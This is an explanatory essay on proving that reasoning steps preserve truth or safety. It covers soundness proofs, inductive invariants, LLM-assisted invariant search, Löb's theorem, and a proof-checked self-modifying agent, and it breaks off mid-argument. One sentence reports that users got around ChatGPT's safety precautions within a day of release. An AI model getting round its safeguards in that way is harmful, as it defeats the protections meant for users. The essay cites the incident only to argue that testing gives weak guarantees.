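# Proving that an AI system's reasoning steps preserve truth or safety

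## What it means for reasoning to preserve truth or safety

A reasoning system starts from premises and draws conclusions in steps. It may be a theorem prover, which is a program that applies fixed logical rules, or a language model, which is a network trained to produce text and often writes out an argument before its answer. Anyone who reads only the conclusion relies on every step before it. A step preserves truth if it can never lead from true statements to a false one. In systems that act, such as robots, controllers or software agents, a step preserves safety if it never leads from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one. Logicians and computer scientists developed both ideas between the 1930s and the 1980s, and their definitions still determine what a proof about an AI system can mean.

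### Formulas, rules and derivations

A formula is a string of symbols that the grammar of a formal language allows. In propositional logic, the simplest such language, letters stand for whole statements and connectives join them: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if ... then". For example, in describing a water tank, V could mean that the inlet valve is open, T that the tank is filling, and L that a warning light is on. The formula V → T means "if the valve is open, the tank is filling".

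A premise is a formula that the reasoner takes as given. An inference rule is a pattern that permits a conclusion of one form to follow premises of given forms. The best-known rule, modus ponens, permits B from A → B and A, whatever formulas A and B may be. Conjunction introduction permits A ∧ B from A and B. A derivation is a finite sequence or tree of steps, each of which is an axiom (a formula that the system accepts without premises), a premise or the result of an inference rule. Three premises about the tank and three inferences give this one:

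1. V → T (premise)
2. T → L (premise)
3. V (premise)
4. T (modus ponens, lines 1 and 3)
5. L (modus ponens, lines 2 and 4)
6. V ∧ L (conjunction introduction, lines 3 and 5)

The rules used in lines 4 to 6 concern only the shape of the formulas, so a machine can check those lines without knowing what a valve is.

Logic defines truth relative to a model, which is an interpretation of the symbols under which each formula is true or false. The letters V, T and L allow eight models, one for each way of making them true or false. A formula A → B is false only in models where A is true and B is false. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every model where all the premises are true. The three premises above are all true in only one of the eight models, the one where V, T and L are all true. V ∧ L is also true in that model, so the premises entail line 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia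 of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* traces this definition to the logician Alfred Tarski in 1936. It also gives an equivalent definition, that an argument is valid if it has no counterexample, meaning a model in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

Now suppose someone infers T from T → L and L. They reason that if the tank is filling, the light is on, and the light is on, so the tank must be filling. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. The model in which L is true and T is false is a counterexample, because it makes both premises true and the conclusion false. This could happen if a technician were testing the bulb. The step is invalid even if the tank is in fact filling, because entailment requires the conclusion to be true in every model where the premises are true.

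A system is sound if premises entail whatever the system derives from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) proves soundness for a standard set of rules for first-order logic, which extends propositional logic with predicates, "for all" and "there exists". The proof is by induction on the number of steps in a derivation.

Adding just one invalid rule, affirming the consequent (inferring P from P → Q and Q), to the ordinary rules of classical logic makes every formula P derivable. The formula L ∨ ¬L is derivable without premises, and so is P → (L ∨ ¬L), since a conditional is derivable whenever its second half is. Affirming the consequent then permits P. A derivation in this system is therefore no longer evidence for its conclusion. The philosopher Arthur Prior made a similar point in 1960 with an invented connective, "tonk", whose rules permit inferring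 "A tonk B" from A and then B from "A tonk B", so that any statement follows from any other.

### Truth of premises, consistency and completeness

Soundness is a relation between derivations and models, and it leaves open whether the premises are true. Suppose the valve is in fact closed and the light is off. The derivation above still ends in V ∧ L, which is false, although every inference in it is correct. A sound system that receives a false premise can conclude anything false that follows from it. (Philosophy textbooks also call a single argument "sound" when it is valid and its premises are true, which is a stronger demand than the soundness of a system.)

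Contradictory premises are worse, because in classical logic any formula follows from V together with ¬V (*ex falso quodlibet*). The system remains sound, since no model makes both premises true and so no counterexample exists. Some logicians reject the inference and work with rules that block it. Contradictions are a practical problem for AI systems that collect their premises from documents. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) observe that real evidence sets contradict themselves.

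Consistency is a weaker property than soundness. A system is consistent if it never derives both a formula and its negation. A sound system that works from no premises is consistent, since no model makes both a formula and its negation true. But a consistent system can be unsound. If we add V to propositional logic as an axiom, the system remains consistent because V is true in some models, but it can now derive that the valve is open without any evidence that it is. Testing whether a language model contradicts itself is therefore useful, but it does not test whether the model's conclusions follow from its premises.

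Completeness is the converse of soundness. A system is complete if it can derive every conclusion that a set of premises entails. A system whose only rule is conjunction introduction is sound but incomplete, because it cannot derive T from V → T and V. First-order logic has rule sets that are both sound and complete. For proof systems in general, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats soundness as a principal condition and warns that completeness cannot always be expected. This priority makes sense for anyone who has to act on the output, because an unsound system may give wrong answers, whereas a sound but incomplete one only leaves some questions unanswered.

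Soundness is also relative to a choice of models, so a claim that a rule is sound is incomplete unless it specifies which models. The classical rule that infers A from ¬¬A is sound for the models described above, but it is rejected by intuitionistic logicians, who do not grant that every meaningful statement is either true or not true. This dispute matters little for AI systems.

### Safety as a property of states and steps

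For a system that acts, states take the place of formulas. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), Leslie Lamport, the computer scientist who introduced the modern distinction between safety and liveness, describes a computation as a state machine. The machine has a set of states, each an assignment of values to variables, a set of permitted initial states, and a relation that fixes which states may come next. In the original paper, *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), Lamport defined a safety property as one that states that something will not happen, and a liveness property as one that states that something must happen. For example, "the tank never overflows" is a safety property, and "the tank is eventually full" is a liveness property.

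Alpern and Schneider made the distinction precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A violation therefore happens at an identifiable point, such as the moment a tank overflows. The requirement that a tank eventually fill is not a safety property, because a tank that is not yet full may still fill later.

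Lamport's 1977 example is a buffer with room for b messages. One process adds messages and another removes them, and the number of messages n must always satisfy 0 ≤ n ≤ b. The two processes can interleave their steps in so many orders that exhaustive testing is impossible. Lamport attached conditions to the points of each process, then checked that the initial state satisfies them and that any step from a state satisfying them leads to another such state. Together, these two checks cover every interleaving without having to examine each one separately.

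An invariant is a property that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves, so it holds in every state the system can reach.

Lamport's retrospective calls this an *inductive* invariant and uses "invariant" alone for any property true in all reachable states. For example, if a counter starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, "the counter is not 7" is an invariant, but it is not inductive, because a step from 5 would lead to 7. Proving it requires the stronger property "the counter is even", which every step preserves and which rules out 7. A safety proof often depends on finding such a stronger property, even when the property people care about is simple to state.

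Soundness in logic is a safety property of reasoning if we take a reasoner's state to be the list of formulas it has reached so far. At the start, the list contains only the premises, so the premises entail every formula on it. Sound rules keep this true as the list grows. A prover that never reaches any conclusion is still sound. Completeness is closer to liveness.

In discussions of AI, though, "safety" usually means more than this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that argues for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, uses the word broadly, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, rather than in the strict sense of formal methods. The two senses are easy to confuse. A proof that a robot arm never enters a marked zone establishes a safety property in the strict sense, but the safety of the people nearby depends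 on whether the engineers drew the zone in the right place.

### Four things to certify

When a developer says an AI system's reasoning is verified, they may mean the inference rules, the program that applies them, the translation between the world and the formal language, or the step that a trained network takes without written rules.

The rules are the easiest of these to handle because they are usually few and short, and one soundness proof covers every derivation that uses them. That proof does not cover the program that checks the derivations, which can have a bug that makes it accept a step no rule permits. The program therefore needs separate evidence that it is correct. Proof assistants such as Lean, in which people or AI systems write formal proofs for a machine to check, reduce this problem by leaving the final check to a small core called the kernel.

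A claim must be translated into a formula before any inference rule applies, and no theorem about the rules can repair a mistake in that translation. Kekatos and colleagues note that a solver's guarantee applies to the formula it received, not to the sentence a person wrote. If the translation is wrong and nobody notices, the result is what they call a "confidently wrong certificate", which they consider worse than no certificate because it survives scrutiny that a bare prediction would not. Their example is the claim that unemployment is falling. The claim doesn't specify the time interval or which revision of the figures to use, so two careful people could write different formulas for it, and a sound prover might prove one and refute the other. Language models increasingly do this translation, called autoformalization, which makes the question of who checks it more pressing. Even with a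 faithful formula, Kekatos and colleagues accept the objection that a claim can follow from the evidence and still mislead, because readers infer more from it than the evidence supports.

A neural network's own step is the hardest to certify. A language model computes its next words from numerical weights, and nobody wrote inference rules into those weights, so there are no rules for a proof to go through one by one. One option is to leave the network uncertified and check its output. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) divides a language model working with Lean into a "statistical proposer", which produces a candidate proof from probabilities computed over past proofs, and a "deductive verifier", which checks whether the candidate is a proof. The proposer can be unreliable because its bad candidates fail the check and only waste time.

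Most advice, plans and explanations that language models write have no such verifier, so the quality of the network's own inferences matters directly. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) introduces ProofGrid, a benchmark of tasks in which language models write and analyse machine-checkable proofs. It concludes that these systems can reason, but mostly "in a semantic space, not a formal one". They often capture the intended structure of an argument, but the proof fails because of a misplaced connective or a stray parenthesis. A similar slip in prose might do no harm, since the same thought can be worded in many ways. The idea behind a failed formal proof may therefore still be right, but a persuasive paragraph does not show that a derivation exists.

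### What each kind of evidence can establish

A single prover may have a proved rule set, a program that its developers have only tested, and a translation that nobody has examined. Calling the whole prover "formally verified" hides these differences, which are the reason for sorting research on the subject by the kind of evidence it supplies rather than by technique.

A theorem can cover every derivation under the rules, or every execution of a state machine, but it holds only under its assumptions. For acting systems, the largest assumption is usually what Dalrymple and colleagues call the world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. If a robot's simulator is inaccurate, a correct proof about the simulated robot may not hold for the real one. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models, safety specifications and verifiers on three separate scales,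 which is sensible because strength on one does not make up for weakness on another.

A certificate is a record, produced together with an answer, that a separate and simpler program can check. It covers only that answer. The six-line derivation about the tank is a certificate for V ∧ L, given its premises, but it doesn't show that the system's next answer is correct. Checking that one answer is often all the user needs. A counterexample also concerns one case, but it refutes the claim that a property holds in every case.

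Statistical guarantees cover most cases. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes research both on systems that are guaranteed to meet their specification and on systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability. Such a probability holds only if future cases resemble the sampled ones in the way the statistics require. It also has to apply to the right unit, whether that is a single step or the whole chain. If each step is correct with probability at least 0.99, given that the earlier steps were, the guaranteed probability that all 50 steps of a chain are correct is only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent.

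Finally, the evidence for safety may be only that no failure has been seen so far. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver's intervention, which suggests that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. But a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have about a 37 percent chance of driving a given million miles without a failure. Conditions can also change, for instance if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars. And adversaries look for failures deliberately rather than sampling at random. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day.

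Their scale for verifiers runs from no quantitative guarantee at level 0, through increasingly thorough testing, to a sound upper bound on the probability of failure at level 9 (including a proof that it is zero) and a proof short enough for people to read and check at level 10. They hold that strong guarantees need at least level 8, where a finite run of the verifier comes with a known bound on how much it has left uncovered. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which covers the structured arguments developers make for a system's safety, holds that no single mode of reasoning is enough, with deduction supplying formal bounds and statistics supplying measured confidence. It says developers should declare which mode supports which claim. The two positions are compatible for a prover's rules, where a proof takes little work relative to what it covers, but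 they diverge for trained networks in open surroundings, where a level 9 guarantee may be unattainable for the property people want.

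## Proofs about the rules: soundness by induction over derivations

Logicians usually use mathematical induction to prove that a set of rules is sound. They prove a claim for the first case, prove that it holds for each later case if it holds for all the earlier ones, and conclude that it holds for every case. In the simplest soundness proof, the cases are the lines of a derivation, and the claim is that each line is true whenever the premises are.

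### The proof for a small system

The lecture notes *First-Order Predicate Logic* build propositional logic from three axiom schemes and one rule. An axiom scheme is a pattern that yields an axiom for every choice of the formulas A, B and C.

- A1: A → (B → A)
- A2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
- A3: (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)
- Modus ponens: from A and A → B, infer B

Derivations in such a system are laborious. Even V → V, "if the valve is open, the valve is open", takes five lines, which follow a derivation in the Open Logic Project's *Axiomatic Derivações*, a chapter of a free logic textbook:

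1. V → ((V → V) → V) (A1)
2. (V → ((V → V) → V)) → ((V → (V → V)) → (V → V)) (A2)
3. (V → (V → V)) → (V → V) (modus ponens, lines 1 and 2)
4. V → (V → V) (A1)
5. V → V (modus ponens, lines 3 and 4)

The soundness proof begins by showing that the axioms are true in every model. A conditional is false only if its first half is true and its second half is false, so we assume that each axiom is false in some model and derive a contradiction. If A1 is false, then A is true and B → A is false, but B → A is false only if A is false. If A2 is false, then A → (B → C) and A → B are true and A → C is false, so A is true and C is false. Since A → B is true, B is true, and since A → (B → C) is true, so is B → C, which makes C true and contradicts C being false. If A3 is false, then B is true and A is false, but then ¬A is true and ¬B is false, so the first half of A3 is false and A3 is true.

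Take any derivation and any model M in which all its premises are true. For the base case, line 1 has no earlier lines for modus ponens to use, so it is a premise or an axiom, and either way it is true in M.

For the induction step, suppose that every line before line k is true in M. If line k is a premise or an axiom, it is true in M for the same reason as line 1. Otherwise, line k is a formula B that modus ponens produced from two earlier lines, A and A → B, which are both true in M by assumption. If B were false in M, then A → B would be false, because A is true. But A → B is true, so B is true in M.

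Therefore every line of the derivation, including the last, is true in M. Since M could be any model that makes the premises true, the premises entail the conclusion.

### What the induction buys and what it requires

The proof needed four checks, one for each scheme and one for the rule, and these cover infinitely many derivations. Testing could not cover them all, because A1 alone has infinitely many instances even if V is the only letter in the language. The checks are also independent, so adding conjunction introduction to the system requires only one more check. If we add affirming the consequent, its check fails, and the model that makes it fail (the warning light is on but the tank is not filling) shows which rule is faulty.

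The proof requires a fixed list of rules, because the induction step goes through each way a line can arise. If a program lets users install new rules, or passes some steps to an outside tool, the proof does not cover derivations that use them. The proof also requires a definition of truth, since the modus ponens case used the exact condition under which A → B is false. LibreTexts' *Soundness*, a textbook chapter by Christopher Leary and Lars Kristiansen, lists five requirements for a logical system. Three allow derivations to be checked mechanically: an algorithm must recognise the axioms, an algorithm must recognise the rules, and each rule must have finitely many premises. The soundness theorem depends on the other two, that the axioms are valid and that the rules preserve truth.

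A less obvious requirement is that each line depends only on earlier lines. The rule "from P, infer P" is sound, but if loops were allowed, a derivation could use it to justify P by P itself. *Circular (Yet Sound) Proofs* (2018) proves the soundness of a restricted kind of looping proof that excludes this example. The theorem also requires that when a rule yields several conclusions at once, at most one of them can be false.

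### A quantifier rule and its side condition

First-order logic can describe individual objects. Let F(a) mean that tank a is full, and ∀xF(x) that every tank is full. A model now consists of a collection of objects, a choice of which object each name refers to, and a choice of which objects each predicate is true of.

Mathematicians often prove something about "an arbitrary triangle" and conclude that it holds for all triangles. The Open Logic Project formalizes this reasoning with a rule for inferring P → ∀xF(x) from P → F(a), provided that the name a occurs neither in the premises of the derivation nor in P. This side condition ensures that the reasoner has assumed nothing special about a.

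Suppose we drop it. The formula F(a) → F(a) is derivable from no premises at all, in the same five lines as V → V. If we treat the first F(a) as P, the unrestricted rule permits

F(a) → ∀xF(x)

which means that if tank a is full, every tank is full. This is false in any model with a full tank called a and an empty one beside it. The system would have "proved" it without a single premise.

The soundness proof needs a new case for the new rule, and the line-by-line argument above no longer works as it stands. Even when the side condition is met, P → F(a) can be true in a model M while P → ∀xF(x) is false there, because a happens to name a full tank in M. The induction must therefore show that the premises entail each line, which is a stronger claim than that the line is true in M because it concerns all models. The modus ponens case also holds for the stronger claim.

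With that change, the new case is short. Suppose the premises entail P → F(a). Take a model M in which the premises and P are true, and pick any object d in it. Let M′ be the same as M except that a now names d. The premises and P do not mention a, so they are still true in M′. Since the premises entail P → F(a), F(a) is true in M′, which means that F is true of d. The change of name did not affect which objects F is true of, so F is true of d in M as well. The object d was arbitrary, so ∀xF(x) is true in M. (If P is false in M, then P → ∀xF(x) is true and there is nothing to prove.)

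The proof also requires that a not appear in the quantified formula, a condition that is easy to miss. F in the rule can stand for a complex formula, which might still mention a after x has replaced only some occurrences of a. From "if tank a is full, tank a is full" we could then derive ∀x(F(x) → F(a)), "if any tank is full, tank a is", which is false if some other tank is full and a is empty. The July 2026 version of the Open Logic Project chapter states the rule with only the conditions on the premises and on P, although its soundness proof assumes this one as well. A prover that implemented the rule exactly as printed would be unsound. Another version of the Open Logic Project text has an error in the same part of the proof, where the induction hypothesis assumes the formula with ∀ that the step is supposed to establish. A human reader will correct both errors without much trouble.

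### The same proof for safe states

LibreTexts proves soundness in a slightly different way, which carries over directly to systems that act. The derivable formulas form the smallest set that contains the premises and axioms and is closed under the rules, meaning that applying a rule to members of the set always gives another member. The set of formulas that the premises entail also contains the premises and axioms and is closed under the rules. The smallest such set must lie inside it, so the premises entail every derivable formula.

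The same argument works for states in place of formulas. The states a system can reach are the smallest set that contains the initial states and is closed under the permitted steps. The set of safe states has both properties if every initial state is safe and every permitted step from a safe state leads to a safe state. It then includes every reachable state, because the reachable states are the smallest such set. The same proof can be written as induction on the number of steps. The system is safe after 0 steps, and if it is safe after n steps, it is safe after n + 1.

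The second check often fails even though the system is safe. Bradley's *Understanding IC3* gives a program with two variables, x and y, which both start at 1. Each step adds 1 to x and adds the old value of x to y. The pair (x, y) runs through (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 4), (4, 7), (5, 11) and so on. We want to prove that y is always at least 1.

The property "y ≥ 1" always holds when the program runs, but it is not inductive. The state x = −1, y = 1 satisfies the property, but the next state, x = 0, y = 0, violates it. The program can never reach x = −1, but the property does not mention x, so it does not exclude that state. Researchers call such a state a counterexample to induction. It shows that the property is too weak to be proved by induction on its own, not that the program is unsafe.

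The solution is to prove a stronger property. The condition x ≥ 0 holds at the start, and adding 1 preserves it. When x ≥ 0, y never decreases, so every step also preserves y ≥ 1. Therefore x ≥ 0 ∧ y ≥ 1 is an inductive invariant, and it implies the property we wanted. For the quantifier rule, we likewise replaced "true in M", which was too weak to carry from one line to the next, with "entailed by the premises".

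Bradley's second program replaces both x and y with x + y at each step. Here, neither "x ≥ 0" nor "y ≥ 1" is inductive alone. The first holds at x = 0, y = −1 but fails in the next state, and the second holds at x = −1, y = 1 but fails in the next state. If both hold in one state, however, x + y is at least 1, so both hold in the next. This reasoning isn't circular, because each part relies on the other's truth one step earlier, and we checked both directly in the initial state.

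Checking an invariant is usually much easier than finding one. Bradley's algorithm, IC3, searches for invariants automatically. For each number i, it keeps a set that includes every state reachable within i steps, and it uses counterexamples to induction to shrink these sets. When two successive sets are equal, no step leads out of the set, so it is inductive. An earlier related method can always settle the question for systems with finitely many states, but *Quokka* (2025), which uses language models to speed up program verification, notes that finding sufficiently strong invariants is undecidable in general, so no algorithm succeeds on every program.

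Language models are now used in the search too. In *CIll* (2026), a language model reads a design and a counterexample to induction and proposes a new invariant that would exclude the counterexample. A model checker, a program that checks properties of state machines, tests whether the proposed invariant is correct and whether the whole collection of invariants is now inductive. The language model needs no soundness proof of its own, because a bad proposal fails one of the two tests.

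But guessing a whole invariant at once can work badly. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from two-phase commit, a protocol in which several computers vote on a transaction and then all commit it or all abort it. Part of the safety property is that the abort flag is raised whenever a computer has decided to abort. In one state, no computer has decided anything, so the property holds, but one is already cleared to abort while the flag is down. Its next step breaks the property. When Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, tried to write the complete invariant in one attempt, it repeatedly included clauses that were too strong. The counterexamples did not show which clause was at fault, and the model kept switching between variants. This is a weakness of the feedback as much as of the model, and working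 clause by clause, as IC3 does, is one way to avoid it.

### Does the proof use the rule it justifies?

The modus ponens case of the soundness proof itself uses modus ponens. The argument is, in effect, that A and A → B are true in M, that if both are true then B is true, and that B is therefore true. Anyone who seriously doubted the rule would have no reason to accept the proof.

Bickenbach (1979), in *Justifying Deduction*, presents this as a dilemma modelled on David Hume's problem about generalising from experience. We could justify deduction by pointing out that valid arguments with true premises have usually had true conclusions, but "usually" is too weak for a rule that is supposed never to fail. We could instead give a deductive justification, but it would be circular.

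Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* is the classic illustration. The Tortoise accepts (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other and (B) that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but declines to accept (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets the Tortoise to grant that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise has Achilles write this down as a further premise, C, but still will not accept Z until they also write down that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Each added premise requires another, without end.

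Engel (2005), in *Dummett, Achilles and the tortoise*, distinguishes four morals that readers have drawn from the story. The most common, which Carroll also drew, is that a rule of inference is not a premise. The five-line derivation of V → V above illustrates this. V → V is not an instance of A1, A2 or A3, so a program that stored every axiom but could not apply modus ponens would never derive it, even if it also stored modus ponens as a formula. The regress therefore shows that a system must simply apply some rules, but not which rules it ought to apply.

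The philosopher Susan Haack pressed exactly this question. Haack (1976), in *The Justification of Deduction*, argues that deduction faces problems analogous to those of justifying generalisation from experience. Her best-known device is a bad rule she calls "modus morons", which infers A from B and A → B. (It is affirming the consequent under a ruder name.) Varzi, reviewing the 1996 book in which Haack reprinted the paper, sets out a "justification" of the bad rule in the style of the usual one for modus ponens:

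1. Suppose that B and A → B are true.
2. Then certainly A → B is true if B is.
3. According to the truth table for →, if A is true, then A → B is true if B is.
4. So A is true.

Line 3 has the form "if A is true, then S", and line 2 is S. Line 4 infers that A is true by modus morons. We want to object that this step is invalid, but someone who doubts modus ponens can say the same about the last step of our own argument. As Varzi explains, Haack's complaint is that such arguments can be given for bad rules as well as good ones, not simply that they beg the question.

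Michael Dummett argued that deduction doesn't need an argument that would persuade a doubter, because nobody really doubts it. He thought we want an explanation of why deduction works, and that a circular argument may provide one. Haack replied that if universal acceptance were enough, any universally accepted belief would be justified, and that a circular explanation can also be given for modus morons.

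The better reply comes from proof theory and compares each rule with the rule for introducing →, which permits A → B once we have derived B from the assumption A. If we have A → B on those grounds and also have A, we can apply that derivation to A and reach B without using → at all. Modus ponens therefore yields only what the grounds for A → B already let us derive, and philosophers call this fit between the two rules *harmony*. If we instead have A → B and B, nothing in the derivation of B from A gives us a way to reach A, so modus morons is not in harmony with the introduction rule. Adding it to the ordinary rules makes every formula derivable, as the earlier derivation from L ∨ ¬L showed, and we can check that derivation without first deciding which rule is valid. In a 2016 response to critics who argued along these lines, Haack agreed that modus morons is out of harmony and would wreck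 any system, but said she had never thought it a good rule.

I think this disposes of modus morons but leaves part of Haack's problem standing, because rival logics are not all absurd.

Intuitionists accept A1 and A2 but reject A3. The check of A3 above assumed that every formula is either true or false in M, which intuitionists dispute, so a classical proof that A3 is sound won't persuade them. Harmony does not clearly settle the matter either, since philosophers have proposed several definitions of it.

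### What the proof shows to someone who accepts the logic

Few people who rely on a theorem prover doubt modus ponens. For them the circularity does little harm, because the proof can still fail if a rule is unsound. If the rules included affirming the consequent, or the quantifier rule without its side condition, ordinary reasoning would produce a counterexample instead of a soundness proof. People who share a background logic can therefore use it to check whether a particular list of rules, exactly as written, contains a mistake.

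Many rules in working provers are also less familiar than the reasoning that justifies them. Resolution, which many automated provers use, derives B ∨ C from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C. Few people would find this rule obvious at first sight, but justifying it only requires considering two cases and doesn't use resolution. In any model where A is true, the second premise makes C true, and in any model where A is false, the first premise makes B true.

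A soundness theorem also narrows down where an error can be. In a LibreTexts exercise, a student has proved, from a set of axioms about numbers, a formula that is false of the ordinary natural numbers. If the rules are sound, either one of the axioms is false of those numbers or some step in the derivation breaks the rules.

*On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* (2017) holds that a logic is justified only relative to some cognitive end. For a prover, that end is to never go from true premises to a false conclusion. Soundness is the claim that the rules serve this end, and its proof draws on a background theory that the reader must already accept. If the system is consistent and includes enough arithmetic, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that this background theory has to go beyond the system itself.

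## What a reasoning system cannot prove about itself

Three theorems from 1931 to 1955 show that no consistent system that uses classical logic and contains ordinary arithmetic can prove the soundness of its own axioms and rules, so its users need a further theory for that proof. This limit matters most for an AI system that changes its own code, since it may have to show, using its current logic, that its future conclusions will be reliable.

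### Tarski, Gödel and Löb

Let T be a consistent first-order theory whose axioms can be recognised by an algorithm and include enough arithmetic. Examples are Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the natural numbers, and ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. Formulas and derivations are finite strings, so we can encode them as numbers and write a formula of arithmetic, □φ, which states that a derivation of φ in T exists. The encoding also allows self-reference. For any property that the language of T can express, there is a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that this very sentence has the property.

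Tarski's theorem shows that if T is consistent, its language has no formula True such that T proves True(φ) ↔ φ for every sentence φ. Self-reference supplies a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ ¬True(L). If such a formula existed, T would also prove L ↔ True(L), which is a contradiction. The same argument shows that no formula in the language picks out exactly the true sentences of that language. ZFC can define truth in any model whose objects form a set, so it can prove that its theorems are true in every such model of ZFC. But it cannot prove that such a model exists, and it cannot define truth for statements about all sets at once.

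Provability in T, unlike truth, can be defined in T's language, so T can express the reflection principle □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ") for every sentence φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only if T already proves φ. The proof of the theorem uses three facts about □.

- (a) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because T can verify a given derivation.
- (b) T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), because modus ponens is one of its rules.
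- (c) T proves □φ → □□φ, which is fact (a) stated inside T.

Now suppose T proves □φ → φ for some φ. Let K be a sentence that T proves equivalent to □K → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. K → (□K → φ) (choice of K)
2. □(K → (□K → φ)) (line 1, fact a)
3. □K → □(□K → φ) (line 2, fact b)
4. □K → (□□K → □φ) (line 3, fact b)
5. □K → □□K (fact c)
6. □K → □φ (lines 4 and 5)
7. □K → φ (line 6 and the supposition □φ → φ)
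8. K (line 7, choice of K)
9. □K (line 8, fact a)
10. φ (lines 7 and 9)

T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only for those φ that it proves anyway. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where φ is 0 = 1. The formula □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. If T proved that, it would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent. Even without the theorem, a proof in T of its own consistency would be poor evidence, since an inconsistent theory proves everything.

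The limit applies to derivations that nobody has seen yet. An actual derivation of φ in T makes φ a theorem without any reflection principle.

### Can a theory assert that its own rules preserve truth?

One natural response is to add a truth predicate to T. For example, we can add to PA a predicate for the truth of PA's original sentences, with axioms such as "a conjunction is true if and only if both halves are", and allow induction on formulas that contain the predicate. The resulting stronger theory proves that every theorem of PA is true, but it still cannot prove its own consistency.

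A more ambitious theory would apply its truth predicate to all its own sentences and treat φ and "φ is true" as interchangeable. The philosopher Hartry Field argues in *What is Logical Validity?* that such a theory cannot in general assert that its own inferences preserve truth. He uses a Curry sentence C, which is equivalent to "if C is true, then 0 = 1". From C we can infer both that C is true and that if C is true, then 0 = 1, so modus ponens yields 0 = 1. If the theory also asserts that this inference preserves truth, it asserts that if C is true, then "0 = 1" is true. That claim is equivalent to C, so the theory proves C and therefore 0 = 1.

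Field's preferred solution restricts conditional proof, the rule for introducing →. The theory can then allow the inference from C to 0 = 1 without including the claim that this inference preserves truth. Field concludes that calling an argument valid means accepting a constraint on belief, roughly that nobody should fully believe the premises without fully believing the conclusion. For ordinary sentences, an argument is still valid exactly when it necessarily preserves truth.

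The logician JC Beall agrees with Field that we cannot affirm that all valid arguments preserve truth. They disagree about another rule, structural contraction, which lets a derivation use one premise several times while counting it once. In 2013 Beall and Julien Murzi proposed two principles for a validity predicate:

- Validity Proof: if B follows from A, then we can prove that the argument from A to B is valid.
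- Validity Detachment: B follows from A together with the claim that the argument from A to B is valid.

Let P be a sentence equivalent to "the argument from P to 0 = 1 is valid". Assume P. Then the argument from P to 0 = 1 is valid, so Validity Detachment gives 0 = 1. We have derived 0 = 1 from P, so Validity Proof shows that the argument is valid, which is equivalent to P. Validity Detachment then gives 0 = 1 with no assumptions. Beall and Murzi hold that anyone who wants to solve such paradoxes by revising logic should give up contraction, because the first half of the argument uses P twice. Murzi and Shapiro (2015) add that the standard arguments against truth preservation also fail without contraction. The argument about C also used C twice.

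Field (2017) replies in *Disarming a Paradox of Validity* that no reading of "valid" should make both principles attractive. If "valid" means derivable in T and we reason in T, Validity Proof holds, but Validity Detachment would give T its own reflection principle, which Gödel's theorem rules out. If we instead reason in a stronger theory that proves T sound, Validity Detachment holds, but Validity Proof fails because we can derive things that are not derivable in T.

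Murzi and Rossi (2017), in *Naïve validity*, object that an argument may be valid without being derivable. They argue that someone who accepts a theory S should also accept that S is sound, and so should accept the stronger theory that adds a reflection principle stating S's soundness. The same reasoning then applies to the stronger theory, and so on. They concede that no theory in this progression proves its own reflection principle. They also describe a notion of validity that satisfies Validity Proof and a version of Detachment, but it requires a logic in which φ does not always follow from φ, and they do not recommend adopting it.

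For theorem provers, Field has the stronger argument. A prover certifies that a statement can be derived in a stated system, and ordinary proof assistants allow premises to be reused freely. Even the short derivation about the water tank used the premise V twice, once to infer T and once to infer V ∧ L. A logic without contraction might escape Löb's theorem, but people do not currently use such a logic to verify software.

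### An agent that acts only on proofs

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study how these theorems affect an agent that modifies itself. Their agent has a fallback policy that fixes a default action for every observation, a "suggester" that looks for something better, and a verifier that checks the suggester's proofs.

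The agent makes an observation o. The suggester may return an action a together with a proof, in a theory T, of

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o))

where EU is expected utility, a number between 0 and 1 that rates how good the results of an action are likely to be. If the proof passes the check, the agent takes action a. If it fails, or the suggester returns nothing, the agent takes the default action. The suggester can be clever and unreliable, much like a language model that proposes proofs to Lean. If everything T proves is true, the agent never does worse in expectation than its fallback, which could simply be "do nothing".

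Now suppose action a replaces the agent with a successor of the same design that uses a theory T′, a new suggester and a new fallback. To approve a, the agent needs a proof in T that a is at least as good as the old default. Fallenstein and Soares break this proof into three claims.

1. The value of a is the average value of what the successor will do, weighted by the probability of each observation it might make next. (A further term covers the chance that something interferes with the successor's workings.)
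2. If the successor always followed its new fallback, the result would be at least as good as the old default.
3. Whatever it observes, the successor does at least as well as its new fallback.

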